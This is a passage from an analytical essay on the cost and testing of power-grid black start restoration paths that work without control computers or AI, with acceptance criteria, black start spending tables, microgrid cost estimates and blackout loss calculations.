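MIT News reports that the researchers behind the base exercises doubt that such large tests are feasible for the public, but think they could work in places important to public safety. A country can test more of the restoration path by dividing it into overlapping stages. One test uses a black start unit to start the next plant, another begins with both plants running and builds an island, and a third joins two islands. The overlaps matter because faults often occur where one company's work ends and another's begins. Real blackouts provide the rest of the evidence if companies keep accurate logs and publish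 them.

### An acceptance list

An assessor should set the pass marks before the tests, since it is tempting afterwards to count a near miss as a pass. The people who wrote the plan also have to stay out of the tests. They fill its gaps from memory, often without noticing, and a plan that works only with their help could fail if an outage happens while they are away.

The marks below apply to one restoration path on a 50 Hz grid. The voltage limits are PJM's, the frequency limits are NESO's, and the 24 hours of communication comes from the Iberian panel. The remaining figures are reasonable starting points that a regulator could tighten.

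| Item | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Written plan | Current printed copies in both control rooms and at every site the plan uses; no mismatches in 20 randomly chosen breakers and settings |
| First unit | Three starts in a row with outside power and data links disconnected, each within the contracted time |
| Cranking path | Every section live, with voltage at 90 to 105% of normal and no unplanned trips |
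| Second plant | Starts using only power from the path and synchronises within the planned time |
| Island | Four hours on real load, with at least ten load blocks and frequency between 47.5 and 52 Hz throughout |
| Communications | 24 hours on backup power without public networks; every site on the path answers within ten minutes |
| Independence | Whole sequence completed with SCADA, EMS and every AI system disconnected from start to finish |
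| Planted errors | Team finds every dangerous one before closing the breaker concerned |
| Staff | Completed by people who did not write the plan, without help from its authors, in no more than 1.25 times the planned time |
| Repeat | Every three years, and after any significant change to protection, voltage regulators or control software |

If a test fails, the company should fix the cause, then repeat that test and any later ones that depend on it. A path that passes every test except the drill with AI disconnected may still restore power, but nobody has shown that it is an independent restoration path.

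## What an independent restoration path costs

A company whose restoration path passes every drill except the one with AI disconnected needs to know what passing that one would cost. The British and Australian restoration accounts don't list independence from AI as a separate cost, so the company has to estimate it by adding up the components. Most of these, such as radios, trained crews and power stations that can start without electricity from the grid, would be worth having even on a grid without AI, and many grid operators already pay for them.

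### What grids pay for black start now

Grid operators pay the owners of black start units to keep them ready. The latest totals are in NESO's *Annual Balancing Services Spend Report 2024 / 2025* (2025), AEMO's *Non Market Ancillary Services (NMAS) report 2024-25* (2025), and the *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor.

| Grid | Year | Total | Per head | Per head in US dollars |
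|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2024/25 | £37.8m | £0.56 | $0.73 |
| PJM | 2025 | $51m | $0.76 | $0.76 |
| Eastern and southern Australia | 2024–25 | A$42.7m | A$1.78 | $1.16 |

PJM's total is $0.06 per MWh, down from $0.09 in 2024, so a household that uses 10 MWh a year pays about 60 cents. PJM's area has 67 million people, according to E&E News' *Electricity costs in PJM climbed 56% in 2025* (2026). The other rows use rounded populations of 67 million and 24 million, and the last column assumes $1.30 to the pound and $0.65 to the Australian dollar.

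The table has no row for Texas because ERCOT buys black start service through tenders, and the payments aren't known when it requests bids. ERCOT's *Black Start Services Request for Proposal* (2025) covers the three years from January 2027, with bids due in February 2026.

Nearly all the British money, £35.7m, went on availability payments, which keep stations ready throughout the year. Studies of whether new providers could supply the service cost another £2m. NESO recorded no spending on tests that year, so its accounts don't show what a test costs. In December 2025 it had 27 generators under contract, typically for five years, according to NESO's *Request for Information* (2025). Divided among those generators, the availability payments come to roughly £1.3m each a year. NESO withholds individual prices for security and commercial reasons.

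NESO's *Restoration Services Voluntary Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) proposes to end separate payments for equipment and studies. Bidders would have to include those costs in their availability fee, so the fee would probably rise even if the service cost no more overall.

Small regions pay more per person because they need a second unit, just as large ones do. Tasmania has fewer than 600,000 people and pays A$7.4m for two units, or about A$13 each. Victoria also has two, and its seven million people pay about A$1.20 each. A separate region of one million people would pay A$4.3m (about US$2.8m) for two units at South Australian prices, or A$7.4m (about US$4.8m) at Tasmanian prices.

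Prices can also change abruptly. Queensland's total cost rose from A$2.9m to A$9.4m when new contracts began in July 2024. Even so, AEMO says the state does not fully meet the restart standard. Outside business hours, it can restart only 705 MW of generation and transmission capability within four hours, while the standard requires 825 MW.

### The price of a shared weakness

Australia's rules come closest to pricing an independent restoration path, because they require the market operator, AEMO, to buy enough black start service to reach a set chance of success in each region. *Review of the System Restart Standard* (2025), by AEMC, which makes the country's electricity market rules, raises the required chance from 90% to 95% on the mainland from July 2027.

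AEMC's example of diminishing returns from adding black start units assumes that each unit works 80% of the time, which is within the historical range of 72 to 83%. The chance that at least one works is 80% with one unit, 96% with two and 99% with three. The second unit therefore adds 16 percentage points and the third only three, although each costs about the same, between A$2.1m and A$6.5m a year depending on the region.

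That calculation assumes independent failures. The new standard also requires AEMO to allow for systemic risks that could affect several units at once. Powerlink, the Queensland transmission company that proposed the change, cited examples such as cyberattacks and the failure of shared communication networks or control platforms. A learned model that controls several black start units would presumably be another such risk.

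Suppose two 80% units share a control platform that is down 5% of the time, and neither can start without it. The chance of success falls to 0.95 × 0.96, or 91%, below the standard. A third unit that doesn't use the platform would bring it to

0.95 × 0.992 + 0.05 × 0.8 ≈ 0.98

at a cost of at least A$2.1m a year. Making the two existing units start from local panels would restore the original 96%, probably for much less. An audit that finds the shared platform could therefore save the company from buying another unit.

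Black start payments can cover the cost of turbines and of protection against computer failures. In its *Response to Deficiency Letter* (2025), the grid operator PJM defends changes to what it pays black start owners, including for the capital cost of complying with NERC's security standards. Customers' bills may therefore already include some of the cost of an independent restoration path, as part of black start charges.

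### A basic tier for one million people

An example region has one million people, 30 substations on its restoration paths and two contracted black start units, which it already pays for. The basic tier adds the crews, voice links, longer backup power, audit and extra tests the region needs to use the units without its control computers or AI.

To compare equipment with yearly expenses, the company can spread its capital cost K over n years at an interest rate r:

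yearly cost = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ).

At 7%, each $1m of equipment costs about $94,000 a year if it lasts 20 years and $142,000 if it lasts ten.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost | Already in place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field staff | Ten extra people at $150,000; five days' training a year for 60 people at $600 a day | $1.7m | Partly |
| Voice links | 40 sites at $100,000 each, lasting ten years; 10% a year for upkeep | $1.0m | Often |
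| Substation backup | 30 generators at $100,000 each, lasting 20 years; 5% a year for upkeep | $0.4m | Sometimes |
| AI audit and repairs | $2m every ten years; $300,000 a year to keep plans current | $0.6m | Rarely |
| Extra isolated starts | Five a year at $118,000 each | $0.6m | Rarely |
| Full drill without AI | $900,000 every three years, mostly for lost production | $0.3m | Rarely |
| Total | | $4.6m | |

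The price of a start is the only one in the table that comes from real accounts. AEMO expects to pay A$3.46m for 19 tests in 2025–26, or about A$182,000 each. More than half of the total is for Queensland, so starts elsewhere may be cheaper. The other prices are assumptions that a company should replace with its own quotes. If every figure in the table doubled, the basic tier would cost $9.2m a year, or $9.20 per person.

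Staff are the largest item, but a company that already employs enough people who can operate switches by hand would pay mainly for training. A company that owns a radio network with long-lasting backup power can also leave out most of the cost in the second row.

A power company without its own communications network should not rely on mobile phones. Chilean rules require main telephone switching centres to have 48 hours of backup power, but mobile base stations need only four. In the February 2025 blackout, a base station with only the minimum backup would have stopped in the early evening, while most customers waited almost nine hours for power, until around midnight.

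Substation backup costs little relative to what it can prevent. In advice to AEMC, AEMO warns that restoration becomes much harder if key substations are still without supply after about ten hours. This is partly why AEMC set eight hours as the target for restoring enough capacity to meet half of average demand.

The table includes the cost of simple starts but not of regular tests along a whole cranking path, because the cost of those tests depends on who pays for the disruption. AEMO planned two extended tests in May 2025, one in South Australia and one in Victoria, but carried out only the South Australian test. AEMC wants clearer rules on when such tests are necessary and a review of whether participants receive adequate compensation.

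The two rows specific to AI, the audit and the drill, come to $0.9m a year. That is about 90 cents per head, slightly more than people in Britain and PJM's area already pay for their black start units. The other $3.7m would also help after a flat battery or a cyberattack in a region that had never used AI.

### Microgrids for essential loads

The basic tier restores the grid but doesn't supply customers while they wait. Microgrids could keep their essential services running. If the region's million people need an average of 50 watts each for essential services, mostly hospitals, water pumps and telephone exchanges, the total is 50 MW. That is about a tenth of the region's average demand, assuming 500 watts per person.

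We assume microgrids cost $2m to $4m per MW to build. This is a planning range, not a measured average, and the result depends heavily on it.

- Building 50 MW costs $100m to $200m.
- Over 20 years at 7%, that comes to $9.4m to $18.9m a year.
- Upkeep at 2% of the building cost adds $2m to $4m.

The microgrids would cost $11.4m to $22.9m a year, or about $11 to $23 per head. With the basic tier included, the region would spend $16m to $27.5m a year, 71 to 83% of it on microgrids. Cheaper radios would make little difference to the total.

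Even the upper figure may be far too low for microgrids that run without fuel. In the earlier energy budget, a town with 200 kW of essential load needed a 6 MWh battery and 1.3 MW of solar panels to get through one dark day. At an assumed $250,000 per MWh of battery and $1.2m per MW of solar, that equipment would cost about $3.1m, or over $15m per MW of essential load. Building enough to cover 50 MW would cost about $765m, or roughly $72 per head a year before upkeep.

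On a budget of $2m to $4m per MW, a microgrid must therefore get much of its energy from generators or include existing solar farms. Generators need fuel deliveries. At 0.27 litres per kWh, 50 MW of diesel generators running at full output burn 324,000 litres a day, or about 11 tanker loads of 30,000 litres. If the fuel company plans its deliveries with AI, a region that has spent over $100m on microgrids still depends on AI in any outage that outlasts its stored fuel.

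A region can also buy less microgrid cover. Five watts per head, perhaps enough for emergency wards, some pumping and telephones, would cost $1.1m to $2.3m a year at the same prices. Adding the basic tier would bring the total to $5.70 to $6.90 per head.

### What a blackout costs

To judge whether an independent restoration path is worth buying, a region needs to know how much a blackout would cost it. The best measurement for a recent national blackout comes from Chile. In *Zero Energy Day*, Gonzales, Ito and Reguant (2026) combined hourly electricity data with card payment records from the two companies that process 93% of the country's card transactions. They compared payments around the blackout of 25 February 2025 with the same period in earlier years, adjusting for the day of the week and the season.

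Economic transactions fell by about 35% on the day of the blackout. People made up nearly half of that loss over the next four days with purchases they had put off. Shops selling durable goods recovered well, but businesses selling perishable goods or services tied to a particular time recovered less.

Gonzales and colleagues estimate the loss at $36m to $70m, for 32.2 GWh of electricity that customers did not receive. That works out to $1,118 per MWh after the recovery and $2,170 before it, or $1.80 to $3.50 for each of Chile's roughly 20 million people.

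This is good evidence about shopping and other card payments, but it leaves out much of the damage, including losses at copper mines, which don't sell their output by card. The energy figure probably leaves out mines and other large users too, because Chile lost 11,066 MW of demand, and three hours at that level would already come to 33 GWh. The study also doesn't measure discomfort, fear or deaths.

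Industrial losses can continue after power returns because restoring the grid does not restore the factories connected to it. POWER Magazine's *The Blackout Behind the Blackout* (2026) makes this point about the 2003 outages in Sarnia, Ontario.

The Chilean values give a rough minimum cost for Spain and Portugal. If the two countries went without 30,000 MW for an average of ten hours, they lost 300 GWh of supply. At $1,118 to $2,170 per MWh, that cost them $335m to $650m, or about $6 to $11 per person. Spain's economic output per person is roughly twice Chile's, so the true cost was probably higher.

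Neither event is a good guide to an outage that lasts for weeks. Cuba's national blackout in March 2026 lasted about 29 hours, and the 2021 outages in Texas lasted several days for some customers. Some purchases, such as a refrigerator, can wait four days, but people need food and medicine throughout a three-week outage. Businesses run out of stock and cash, and water and sewage systems may fail. Each further day therefore probably costs more than the one before, an increase that a loss per MWh measured over nine hours can't show.

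### When each tier pays for itself

A tier pays for itself when the yearly probability of an outage in which it helps is at least

p = C / L

where C is the tier's yearly cost and L is the loss it prevents each time. The table uses the higher Chilean value of $2,170 per MWh, then an assumed $10,000 to allow for damage that card payments don't show. The region's average demand is 500 MW.

| Tier and what it achieves | Energy supplied that would otherwise be lost | Break-even at $2,170 per MWh | Break-even at $10,000 per MWh |
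|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tier shortens a blackout by six hours | 3,000 MWh | 71% a year | 15% a year |
| Basic tier turns a week-long blackout into a one-day one | 72,000 MWh | 2.9% a year | 0.6% a year |
| Microgrids supply essential loads for 16 hours | 800 MWh | Never | Never |
| Microgrids supply essential loads for three weeks | 25,200 MWh | 21 to 42% a year | 4.5 to 9.1% a year |

With the lower Chilean value, the probabilities in the third column would nearly double.

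The basic tier is hard to justify by the six hours it would save, because no developed country has a national blackout in as many as 15% of years. It makes sense if it could keep a day without power from becoming a week. An outage could last that long if substation batteries ran down, the black start units failed and nobody could reach the crews. Preventing one such outage in 34 years would cover the cost at the higher Chilean value.

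To estimate usage payments, AEMO assumes a total blackout once every 20 years. If control computers or AI are also unavailable in one of every three blackouts, a company needs its independent path once in 60 years. To pay for themselves, the two AI items would then have to prevent $54m of damage each time ($0.9m × 60). Avoiding the week-long blackout saves $156m at the higher Chilean value, so the two items would need to account for just over a third of that saving. Radios, crews and tested units are also useful in the other two blackouts.

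The two failures are likely to occur together more often than they would by chance, because a blackout can disable the computers, as it did in Transelec's control centre.

AEMC values an ideal restoration capability across Australia's main grid at A$646m a year, or about US$17.50 per person, after accounting for the probability of a blackout. The basic tier, at US$4.60 per person, would be worth buying if it raised the chance of an effective restoration by 26 percentage points. A region whose plan would otherwise fail without its computers might gain that much, but one with good manual procedures would not.

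AEMC's estimate of the benefit ranges from A$80m to A$1,600m, depending on the assumptions. At the low end, the benefit is $2.20 per head, and the basic tier could never pay for itself. At the high end, the basic tier would pay for itself if it raised the chance of success by just 11 points. Even A$80m exceeds the A$44m Australia expects to spend, which is strong evidence that some black start service is worth having. The comparison is much weaker evidence that the last unit is worth buying, because AEMC's calculation of the best number of units for each mainland region ranges from one to three.

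### Deaths and rare catastrophes

Microgrids look like a poor investment in the table partly because its value for electricity is the same for a hospital as for any other customer. If a three-week outage happens once a century, microgrids would cost $1.1bn to $2.3bn over that century and prevent only $55m of economic loss, even at the higher Chilean value. If avoiding a death is worth $10m, they would have to prevent about 110 to 220 deaths among the million people to make up the difference.

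A region of that size normally has between 500 and 600 deaths in three weeks, so the microgrids would have to prevent a rise of roughly 20 to 40%. That is conceivable in a severe winter or heatwave if water, dialysis and emergency care would otherwise stop, although 50 watts per person would not heat homes. Preventing that many deaths is less likely in mild weather, or where hospitals already have generators and enough fuel.

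Nobody can read the probability of such an outage from experience. If a grid has run for 50 years without a total blackout, its owner can rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly probabilities above

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%.

Ruling out an annual probability of 0.6% would take about 500 years without the event, and the grid would have changed completely long before then. So an analyst can calculate the break-even probability but has to argue about whether the real probability is above or below it.

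Averaging also makes a 1% chance of losing $1bn equal to a certain loss of $10m. Most people insure their houses because they prefer a small certain loss to a small chance of a ruinous one, and a government may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid an outage that society could not easily recover from. This argument supports the basic tier more than full microgrid cover, because the basic tier shortens the outage for everyone at a fraction of the price.

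### Everyday benefits and lost efficiency

A microgrid's solar panels and battery can also earn back part of its cost in ordinary years. The 1.3 MW of solar panels in the town example would produce about 1,700 MWh a year. At $50 per MWh, that is worth $85,000, or nearly 60% of the panels' yearly cost of $147,000.

Local outages are far more common than national ones. The Redwood Coast microgrid covered about 23 hours of outages a year, while a 16-hour national blackout every 20 years averages less than one hour a year. If Redwood Coast's customers use half their peak demand on average, the microgrid supplies about 3.7 MWh a year during outages, worth $37,000 at $10,000 per MWh. At $2m to $4m per MW, a microgrid of that size would cost $62,000 to $125,000 a year before upkeep, so the value of avoiding local outages would alone cover 30 to 60% of that cost.

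The best places to build microgrids first are therefore the ends of long, exposed power lines, such as those serving Borrego Springs and Hot Springs. A city hospital with a reliable supply may get more for its money from a larger fuel tank and from testing its generator with the grid disconnected.

Keeping manual modes also costs money, because a company may run its grid less efficiently while staff practise without AI. Suppose learned forecasts and dispatch advice save 0.5% of the region's wholesale energy bill. At 500 MW and $50 per MWh, the bill is $219m a year and the saving is about $1.1m. Running 5% of shifts without AI would lose roughly $55,000 of that saving. Banning AI would lose the full $1.1m, which is more than the $0.9m a year for the audit and the drill.
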